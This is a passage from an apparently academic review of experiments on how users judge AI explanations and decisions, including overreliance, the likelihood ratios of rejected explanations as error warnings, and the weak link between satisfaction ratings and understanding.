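| Help from the AI | Correct answers | Right advice rejected |
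|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | – |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| Advice with a sound explanation | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Advice with a faulty explanation | 86.0% | 14.0% |

Participants rejected correct advice nearly twice as often with a faulty explanation as with a sound one (p = .021), as expected if people use the explanation to judge the decision. But the rejection rate with faulty explanations did not differ significantly from the rate with advice alone, so more of the gap seems to come from sound explanations reassuring people than from faulty ones raising doubts. People who override correct advice are relying on the AI too little, although Spitzer and colleagues interpret the high number of rejections as overreliance.

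Some participants apparently accepted a false explanation along with a right decision, as we would expect from the first and third views. Afterwards, everyone described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. People who had seen faulty explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice (p = .046).

Participants rated their trust in AI at the end, but they did not rate individual explanations, which would have shown how many of them noticed the faults. Trust averaged 48.8% of the maximum with sound explanations, 47.1% with faulty ones and 44.7% with advice only. The group without AI help averaged 46.3%, so the scale probably measured mostly what people had thought of AI beforehand. The similar scores are therefore poor evidence that participants overlooked the faults.

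*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined the same problem in a bird-identification experiment with 136 participants. According to Spitzer and colleagues, it showed that incorrect explanations can deceive people with no knowledge of the subject and lead them to rely on the AI inappropriately. Kayser and colleagues point out that the experiment treated explanations as either correct or incorrect and did not define what makes an explanation correct when the advice is wrong. It can therefore show how faulty explanations affect whether people accept right labels, as the bird study by Bogani and colleagues did with wrongly detected features, but it has no clear case of a sound explanation for a wrong label.

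### Sound explanations of wrong decisions

Kayser and colleagues came closer to testing all four combinations. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, and the AI suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia. The AI's suggestion was right 70% of the time. The participants saw 20 of the X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. For each X-ray, they said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers divided the explanations into a better and a worse half.

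When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was in the better half, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. This supports the third view, whose effect should be clearest in this case. True information about the X-ray seems to have made a false suggestion more convincing to people with medical training who were not specialist radiologists.

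Saliency maps had a different effect. When a map's quality did not match the suggestion's, participants were 4.9% less accurate than without an explanation. This figure combines good maps of wrong suggestions, which could mislead people into agreeing, with poor maps of right suggestions, which could lead them to reject the suggestion. When the suggestion was right and the explanation poor, participants were 6.6% more accurate with text than with maps, apparently because they accepted suggestions more readily with poor text than with poor maps. Whether an explanation reveals or hides an error may therefore depend partly on its form.

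These results are less certain than they look. Explanations in the better half could still contain mistakes, because they were only better than the others. Some of the differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The most robust finding was that maps and text together helped people when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion.

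The usefulness ratings give some support to the first view. Participants rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the AI, and the gap between agreeing and disagreeing was larger for text than for maps. But they reported their agreement and rated usefulness after reading the explanation, so a convincing text could have caused the agreement. The ratings also didn't depend on the suggestion alone, since among people who agreed with a wrong suggestion, those who saw a more correct explanation tended to rate it as more useful.

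The moral-verdict experiment by Park and colleagues also contains all four combinations. The table shows how many participants reported an error in the reasoning, depending on whether the verdict matched the benchmark label.

| Reasoning chain | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

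The share of error reports differed by 17 to 27 points depending on the verdict for every kind of chain, including the clean ones, as we would expect if people judge the explanation by the decision. But contradictions also raised the share of error reports, by 51 points when the verdict matched the label and by 55 points when it did not. About half of the participants who saw a contradiction or a hallucination reported an error even though the verdict matched the label, which would be unlikely if they had looked only at the verdict.

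The same figures bear on whether belief changes how people reason or only the standard they apply. If a doubtful verdict made people read more carefully, they should have been better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. A rough calculation from the table gives a d′, which measures this ability, of 1.9 for contradictions with matching verdicts and 1.5 with non-matching ones, and of 1.3 and 0.6 for omissions. Participants who saw a non-matching verdict reported more errors of every kind, including errors that were not there, but were no better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. This fits the view that they applied a stricter standard. However, the calculation depends heavily on the 4% figure for clean chains, which would be only about four people if the groups were equal in size.

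People could also disagree about whether the clean chains for non-matching verdicts were sound, since some of the 27% may have been rejecting a moral premise. Factual questions would make a clearer test, because annotators could check every statement in the explanation without sharing the participants' values.

### Accuracy and faithfulness of whole systems

A sound explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Papenmeier and colleagues varied faithfulness instead of soundness. They built a classifier with 76% accuracy in addition to the classifiers with 97% and 3% accuracy. Each participant saw one classifier label 15 tweets. Some participants saw four highlighted words per tweet that had strongly influenced the label, others saw about four words highlighted at random, and the rest saw no highlights.

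The researchers checked whether the highlights were faithful by deleting all the other words and running the classifier again. The classifier gave the same label for at least 97% of the tweets with the faithful highlights, and for 72% to 77% with the random ones. Since there were only two labels, agreement by chance would have been about 50%.

The table shows the average trust reported by the 286 participants whose answers were valid.

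| Accuracy of the classifier | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier, as expected if people use odd evidence to judge a system. But participants trusted the 3% classifier no more with faithful highlights than with random ones. They may have dismissed the system because of its labels and ignored the highlights, or their trust may already have been too low for random highlights to reduce it much. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern. Contradictions lowered trust by 1.35 points when the verdict matched the label but by only 0.42 when it did not, and in the latter case trust was already below 2 on a scale that starts at 1.

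The experiment cannot separate the causes for a single decision. Participants rated the system only after seeing all 15 tweets, so we cannot tell whether someone who doubted a particular label also objected to the words highlighted in that tweet. Randomly highlighted words also tend to look nonsensical, so participants may have trusted the 76% classifier less because the highlights looked implausible, whether or not they were faithful. Papenmeier and colleagues say future studies should test explanations that look meaningful but do not reflect the model.

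### Recording judgements in order

Papenmeier and colleagues also had participants classify the same tweets before seeing the system, which shows who changed their minds. The 97% classifier typically made one mistake in a set of 15 tweets. Participants switched from the right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. The faithful highlights appear to have led some participants to abandon a right answer.

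That would be striking evidence for the third view if it held up. But with about 30 people in each group and one mistake per person, 36% is only around a dozen people. The 76% classifier gives a better estimate because it made three or four mistakes per set, and the figures for it were 12%, 13% and 11%. The researchers call the measure ambiguous and want others to validate it.

A more informative experiment would also record what the user thinks of the decision before she sees the explanation. She first gives her own answer and says how sure she is. She then sees the decision and says whether she thinks it is right. Finally, she sees the explanation, rates it and judges the decision again. If she doubted the decision before she saw the explanation, the explanation cannot have caused her doubt.

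| | Doubt the decision after the explanation | Accept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted it before | 30 | 10 |
| Accepted it before | 12 | 48 |

The number of people who doubted the decision rose only from 40 to 42, but 12 people began to doubt it after reading the explanation and 10 stopped doubting it. Some people change their minds whenever they judge something a second time, so the experiment also needs a group that judges the decision twice without an explanation. If five people in that group switched in each direction, the explanation would account for about seven of the 12 people who began to doubt and five of the 10 who stopped.

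The ratings of the 40 early doubters would help to test the first view. If they rate a sound explanation lower than the other 60 do, their doubts may have lowered their ratings, or they may be experts with higher standards. To tell which, the researcher needs to know how the same 40 people rate equally sound explanations of decisions they accept.

Researchers can also ask users to rate an explanation before they know the decision. This works for a saliency map, as long as the map doesn't give the label away. The researcher could show everyone the same map and add a wrong label for a randomly chosen half. If people who see the label rate the map lower, the label must be the reason. This would not work for most chains of thought, because a reader can usually guess the answer from the reasoning.

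Researchers could also create doubt themselves. After users rate an explanation, the experimenter tells a random half that the decision was wrong, then asks everyone to rate the explanation again. The two groups have seen the same case and should contain similar people, so any difference between their second ratings comes from what the experimenter told them. However, participants may guess what the researcher expects, and doubt raised by someone else may not affect people the way their own doubt does.

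Asking for a judgement at each step can also change how people respond. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, and people who know that another question is coming may read more carefully than usual. Such an experiment would be good for finding out which influences exist, but probably not for measuring how strong they are in everyday use.

### Comparing ratings within users and within items

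Randomly assigning people to groups makes the groups similar on average, but it does not remove the link between doubt and rejection that comes from suspicious people or difficult cases. To account for suspicious people, a researcher must compare the same user's ratings of explanations for decisions she doubts and decisions she accepts. Her general generosity or suspicion affects both ratings, so the comparison removes it. To account for difficult cases, such as a blurry photograph or an odd map, the researcher must also compare ratings of the same item from users who doubted the decision and users who accepted it.

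Neither comparison is enough alone. A single user may doubt exactly those decisions that come with bad explanations, and the users who doubt a single decision may be exactly the experts. A simple model combines the two comparisons:

rating = user's baseline + item's baseline + *c* × doubt + *d* × fault

Here *doubt* is 1 if the user doubts the decision and 0 otherwise, and *fault* is 1 if the explanation is faulty and 0 otherwise. *c* is the change in the rating associated with doubt when the user, the item and the quality of the explanation stay the same, and *d* is the change associated with a faulty explanation. If users judged the explanation only by the decision, *c* would be clearly negative and *d* would be about zero. If *d* is clearly negative, users notice the quality of the explanation whatever they think of the decision.

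In the X-ray study, accuracy varied more between items (the images) than between participants. Kayser and colleagues' statistical model of accuracy had a separate baseline for each participant and each image, and the variance of these baselines was five times as large for images (0.295) as for participants (0.059). Suppose an average participant judges an average image correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy would fall to about 58% on an image one standard deviation harder, but only to about 65% for a participant one standard deviation weaker. A study that ignored differences between images would therefore overlook the larger source of variation.

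Their model of the usefulness ratings had the same kinds of baselines, and each participant rated about 60 explanations. Sceptical participants and difficult X-rays are therefore unlikely to account for the whole link between agreeing with the AI and calling its explanation useful. The researchers could also compare the same X-ray with and without an explanation. But each X-ray had only one suggestion, either right or wrong, so they could not compare a right and a wrong suggestion for the same X-ray.

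Park and colleagues used both verdicts for every scenario, so differences between the scenarios cannot explain why participants reported more errors with non-matching verdicts. But each participant judged only one case. If someone disagreed with the verdict and also found an error in the reasoning, the study cannot show whether she would find errors in any reasoning she was given.

The two designs can be combined, but a user who saw the same case with two different decisions would notice the change. The researcher can instead prepare all four versions of every case and show each user only one of them, varying the version across cases so that every user sees all four combinations. With 40 cases and 200 users, each user would rate ten explanations of each kind, and 50 users would rate each version of each case. Users would still decide for themselves which decisions to doubt, so an expert might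 doubt the same cases in which she can see what is wrong with the explanation. To show which opinion came first, the researcher would still need to have users judge the decision before they see the explanation, or tell a random half of them that the decision was wrong.

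## What a rejected explanation tells an evaluator about the decision

An evaluator often learns what users think of a system's explanations long before she learns which decisions were wrong. Doctors testing a diagnostic system can rate its explanations the same day, but it may take months of follow-up to find the wrong diagnoses. In the meantime, the evaluator may want to treat rejected explanations as warnings and check the decisions they explain first.

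A rejected explanation can be a useful warning that the decision may be wrong, whatever led to the rejection. If blurry photographs lead to both wrong labels and odd explanation maps, an odd map is still a sign that the label may be wrong. The warning's usefulness depends on how much more often users reject the explanations of wrong decisions than those of right ones.

### From rejections to the probability of an error

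The calculation needs three quantities:

- *s*, the share of wrong decisions whose explanation users reject
- *f*, the share of right decisions whose explanation users reject
- *b*, the share of all decisions that are wrong

The likelihood ratio is *s*/*f*. The probability that a decision is wrong, given that the user rejected its explanation, is

P(wrong given rejected) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

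Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Users reject the explanations of 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones, which makes 60 and 180 rejections. A rejected explanation then belongs to a wrong decision in 60 of 240 cases, or 25%. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so a rejection raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. If the two rejection rates, *s* and *f*, are equal, the ratio is 1 and a rejection carries no information about the decision, however often users reject explanations.

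How strongly a rejected explanation indicates a wrong decision depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If users are three times as likely to reject the explanation of a wrong decision as that of a correct one, and the system is wrong half the time, 75% of rejected explanations would belong to wrong decisions. Several experiments on this subject used an error rate of 50%, so their rejected explanations look like much better warnings than they would be for a more accurate system. At an error rate of 10%, the ratio has to reach 9, rather than 3, before a rejected explanation is as likely to belong to a wrong decision as to a correct one, and at 1% it has to reach 99.

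An evaluator also needs to check the error rate among decisions whose explanations users accept. In the example, users accept the explanations of 40 wrong decisions and 720 right ones, so 5.3% of the decisions in this group are wrong. That is about half the original rate, but the group still includes 40 of the 100 errors.

### Disbelief when users cannot see the label

If users can see the decision, they may reject the explanation because they already know the decision is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this by hiding the class names. Participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not whether the prediction was, say, "sparrow" or "wren". They then said how confident they were that the prediction was correct.

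The researchers tested four explanation methods with 50 participants in each study. Grad-CAM draws a saliency map after the classifier has made its prediction. BagNet's map is part of the calculation, because the model adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph with small patches from training photographs. The researchers used all four methods to explain classifications of bird species, and also used Grad-CAM and BagNet to explain classifications from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things.

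Participants judged the prediction, so their disbelief is only a proxy for rejecting the explanation. It is a fairly good proxy, because they had little besides the explanation to base their judgment on. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Photographs and method | Wrong predictions disbelieved (*s*) | Right predictions disbelieved (*f*) | *s*/*f* | Error rate among disbelieved predictions |
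|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 32.8% | 27.6% | 1.19 | 11.7% |
| Birds, BagNet | 42.4% | 24.4% | 1.74 | 16.2% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 46.4% | 26.8% | 1.73 | 16.1% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 37.2% | 34.0% | 1.09 | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 44.8% | 29.2% | 1.53 | 14.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 35.6% | 34.0% | 1.05 | 10.4% |

With Grad-CAM maps of birds, disbelief raises the probability of an error from 10% to only 11.7%. Given 1,000 predictions, an evaluator who checked the 281 or so that were disbelieved would find 33 errors, compared with 28 if she checked 281 at random. Even this small advantage may be due to chance, because participants disbelieved 32.8% of wrong predictions and 27.6% of right ones, a small difference for a group of 50 people who varied widely. The differences of 15 points or more in the table are more reliable, but at least five of every six disbelieved predictions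 would still be right.

The ratio depends on the task as well as the method. BagNet had the highest ratio for birds and the lowest for ImageNet, so an evaluator cannot assume that *s* and *f* measured on one task hold for another.

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations tend to make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. The experiment does not establish that the explanations caused the trust, because no participants judged predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because, with the class names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. Participants may have trusted the predictions because they assumed that a classifier is usually right.

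In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible predictions side by side and picked the prediction they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about chance. They could still identify the classifier's choice in 53.6% of the cases where it was wrong. The maps seem to have contained some information about which class the classifier favoured but almost none about whether that class was correct, so a saliency map can be faithful and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

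### Physicians' judgments of attention maps

Experts might be better at recognising the explanations of unreliable predictions. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* with a model that uses an MRI scan and 18 items of clinical information, such as age and tumour size, to predict whether rectal cancer has spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. Its attention maps show how much weight it gave to each part of the scan and each clinical item. The correct answers came from examining tissue after surgery.

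A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years' experience, agreed on a score for every scan map without knowing whether the cancer had spread. They gave 1 if the model's attention was mainly on the pelvic lymph nodes, 2 if it was divided equally between the nodes and other areas, and 3 if it was mainly elsewhere. They also ranked the 18 clinical items by relevance, and the researchers measured how closely the model's ranking matched the doctors' for each patient.

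Among the 100 test patients, neither measure was noticeably correlated with whether the model was right (0.03 for the scan maps and −0.03 for the clinical items). A map that an experienced physician would reject was therefore no more likely to accompany a wrong prediction than one she would accept.

A model can focus on the right region and still make a wrong prediction. Some metastases are too small to see on a scan, and lymph nodes can also swell because of inflammation. In both cases, a map focused on the nodes would get a good score, but the prediction could easily be wrong.

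The researchers then asked whether the physicians' judgments could improve on another warning sign, the model's estimated uncertainty. They ran the model 100 times on slightly different crops of each scan, some of them mirrored, and used the variation in its predicted probability to estimate how likely each prediction was to be wrong. These estimates had a correlation of −0.30 with correct predictions, so the model was right less often when its estimated uncertainty was high. Adding the physicians' agreement with the explanations did not improve the estimates, which then had a correlation of −0.28.

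Kobayashi and colleagues warn that superficially convincing explanations could lead physicians to rely on uncertain predictions. They did not observe this, since the physicians in their experiment rated maps and made no treatment decisions. The experiment does show that physicians' approval of these maps was a poor reason to rely on a prediction.

The study cannot rule out a modest benefit. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the scan scores runs from about −0.17 to 0.22. Physicians gave the worst score to 38% of the maps. At the most favourable end of the interval, they would have rejected roughly 48% of the maps for wrong predictions and 31% of those for right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The model was also weak, as it was right for 60 of the 100 patients and answering "no spread" for everyone would have been right for 57. Explanations of a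 better model might distinguish its errors more clearly.

### What rejection adds to doubt

When users can judge the decision, their rejection of its explanation may only reflect their opinion of the decision. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A user doubts 60 of the wrong decisions and 40 of the right ones. She rejects 90% of the explanations for decisions she doubts and 10% of the rest, whether the decision is right or wrong.

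| The user's opinion | Number of decisions | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the decision and rejects the explanation | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| Doubts the decision but accepts the explanation | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Accepts the decision but rejects the explanation | 90 | 14 | 15.6% |
| Accepts both | 810 | 126 | 15.6% |

She rejects 180 explanations, and 68 of them (38%) belong to wrong decisions. Only 20% of all decisions are wrong, so her ratings of the explanations would help an evaluator who sees nothing else to identify wrong decisions. Here *s* is 34%, *f* is 14% and the likelihood ratio is 2.4.

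But the evaluator could have asked the user whether she doubted the decision. Of the decisions she doubts, 60% are wrong, compared with 15.6% of those she doesn't doubt, and both rates are the same whether or not she rejects the explanation. Once the evaluator knows whether she doubts a decision, the rejection is no further evidence that it is wrong. She also accepts the explanations for 132 of the 200 wrong decisions.

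Suppose the user still rejects the explanations of 90 decisions she accepts, but 28 of these decisions are wrong instead of 14. The error rate among them is then 31%, compared with 14% for decisions where she accepts both. The rejected explanations now provide a warning about errors she has not detected. An evaluator who pooled all rejected explanations would see the error rate rise from 38% to 46% and could easily miss the reason.

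In the moral-verdict experiment by Park and colleagues, participants' reports of errors in the clean reasoning chains had a high but imprecise likelihood ratio of almost 7 (27% against 4%). The information probably came from participants' opinions of the verdict, and asking about the verdict directly would have been a simpler way to get it.

Palod and colleagues recorded both opinions in their experiment with exam problems. The table shows how many of the AI's answers were wrong for each combination of opinions, reconstructed from their published percentages. It covers the 200 answers that came with a reasoning trace, and half of those answers were wrong.

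| Participant's judgment | Called the trace unhelpful | Called the trace helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted the answer | 38 of 56 wrong (68%) | 8 of 15 wrong (53%) |
| Accepted the answer | 11 of 31 wrong (35%) | 43 of 98 wrong (44%) |

Participants called the trace unhelpful for 49% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.29. They doubted 46% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.84, so their doubts were the better warning of an error. The trace ratings added no consistent information beyond those doubts. Unhelpful traces were associated with more errors among doubted answers and fewer among accepted ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

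However, participants judged the answer after reading the trace. If a strange step made someone doubt the answer, her doubt already reflects what she learned from the explanation, so her rating of the trace cannot add that information. Doubt recorded after reading the trace cannot show whether explanations help users detect errors, but it is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether ratings of explanations are worth collecting as well.

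An evaluator can test whether rejected explanations help identify wrong decisions by using a statistical model to predict errors, first from users' doubt alone and then from doubt and rejection together. If adding rejection doesn't improve predictions for cases that were not used in fitting, the explanation ratings are redundant for this purpose. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the physicians' judgments this way, with the model's uncertainty in place of the user's doubt. The test requires the correct answers for a sample of decisions, including decisions that nobody doubted.

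### Reporting both rejection rates

The likelihood ratio can improve while more errors go unnoticed. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, 14 AI models judged answers to questions about images. The models rejected answers rather than explanations, but the arithmetic is the same.

| What the judges saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% | 1.82 |
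| Answer with a chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 2.44 |

When the judges saw a chain of thought, a rejection was a stronger sign that the answer was wrong. But they also accepted about 71 of every 100 wrong answers, up from 58 without it. An evaluator who reported only the strength of that sign would present this as progress. She would not have noticed the problem from overall accuracy either. It fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the additional errors.

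Cai and colleagues found that, on average, the explanations clearly lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer but had no clear effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people using AI miss this kind of shift when they report only accuracy and agreement with the AI.

The best threshold depends on the users and the system. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the user and can worsen them when the user is more accurate. Where missed errors do serious harm, a high *s* may be worth having even if *f* is also high. An evaluator should therefore report *s* and *f* separately, along with the system's error rate in actual use.

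The evaluator also has to say what counts as a rejection. On a seven-point scale, she might count every rating below 4, or only ratings of 1. The stricter definition will often give a higher ratio because it includes only the explanations that users disliked most, but it will miss many of the errors. Reporting both rates for several cut-offs would be better than choosing the cut-off with the highest ratio.

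A difference in average ratings can be statistically significant even when a rejected explanation is only weak evidence that the decision was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using the AI's explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% of the time when it was wrong. This difference was highly significant (p < .001), but if an unused explanation counts as a rejected one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.17. A rejection would then raise the probability that the AI was wrong from, for example, 10% to 11.5%.

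### Low ratings and appropriate trust

Appropriate trust means accepting right decisions and rejecting wrong ones. Low ratings for the explanations of detected errors cannot show that users do this, because they leave out the errors that users missed. In the invented example, the user accepts 140 of the 200 wrong decisions, even though she rejects 90% of the explanations for the errors she detects. An evaluator must look at whether users followed each wrong decision, including the ones they didn't detect. A user can rate an explanation one out of seven and still follow the decision because she has no better idea.

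Low ratings also don't prove that the explanation method is poor. Suppose users give an explanation 5 points out of 7 when they accept the decision and 3 when they doubt it, and an evaluator tests two methods on the same 100 wrong decisions. With the first method, users detect 60 of the errors, and the average rating is 3.8. With the second, they detect 30, and the average is 4.4. The second method gets the higher rating even though it helped users find half as many errors.

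An evaluator also shouldn't credit the explanations just because users detect errors. Palod and colleagues warn against taking more accurate judgments as evidence of better explanations. The evaluator needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, and has to check how many correct decisions each group rejects.

High ratings are no safer to interpret. If users trust wrong decisions almost as much as right ones, as Aziz's eight raters did, *s* and *f* will be close together and the ratings will be of little use for detecting errors.

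### Satisfaction and understanding

Evaluators also use satisfaction ratings to judge whether explanations help people understand a system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with how well people could predict a simulated AI's decisions. The 200 participants saw line graphs and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every graph contained a short peak or valley that determined the class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured overlay showed which part of the graph the AI had supposedly used.

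One group saw the overlay in exactly the right place. The others saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive part. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for another 20 without it. Afterwards, they rated five statements about the explanations, such as whether the explanations were helpful and whether they understood how the AI worked.

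The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so it made no errors that could have lowered the ratings. Even so, the ratings were only weakly related to how well participants could predict its decisions. Averaged over the four groups, none of the five ratings correlated above 0.24 with the share of correct predictions, although the ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83). Participants seem to have formed a general impression of the explanations that was mostly separate from what they had learned.

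The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct explanations and were mostly near zero in the other groups. With the 70% overlay, participants predicted 54% of the decisions correctly, barely better than guessing, yet 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the fully correct overlay, participants predicted 69% correctly, and 59% agreed that they understood.

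The correlations are near zero partly because hardly anyone in the two groups with the least accurate overlays learned the task. No participant in either group predicted more than 75% of the decisions correctly, so there was little difference in skill for the ratings to correlate with. This explains less about the 85% group, where some people did well but most ratings were still unrelated to performance. With about 50 people in each group, though, the individual correlations are imprecise.

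Predicting the AI's decisions is also an incomplete measure of understanding. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern the AI used. Because each person rated the explanations only once, at the end, the study cannot show whether a low rating for a particular explanation would have been a useful warning.

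Baer and colleagues found a link between satisfaction and performance only when the explanations were fully correct. An evaluator of a real system usually does not know how correct its explanations are, so she cannot tell from satisfaction ratings alone whether they are linked to performance. This gives her a reason to test understanding directly.
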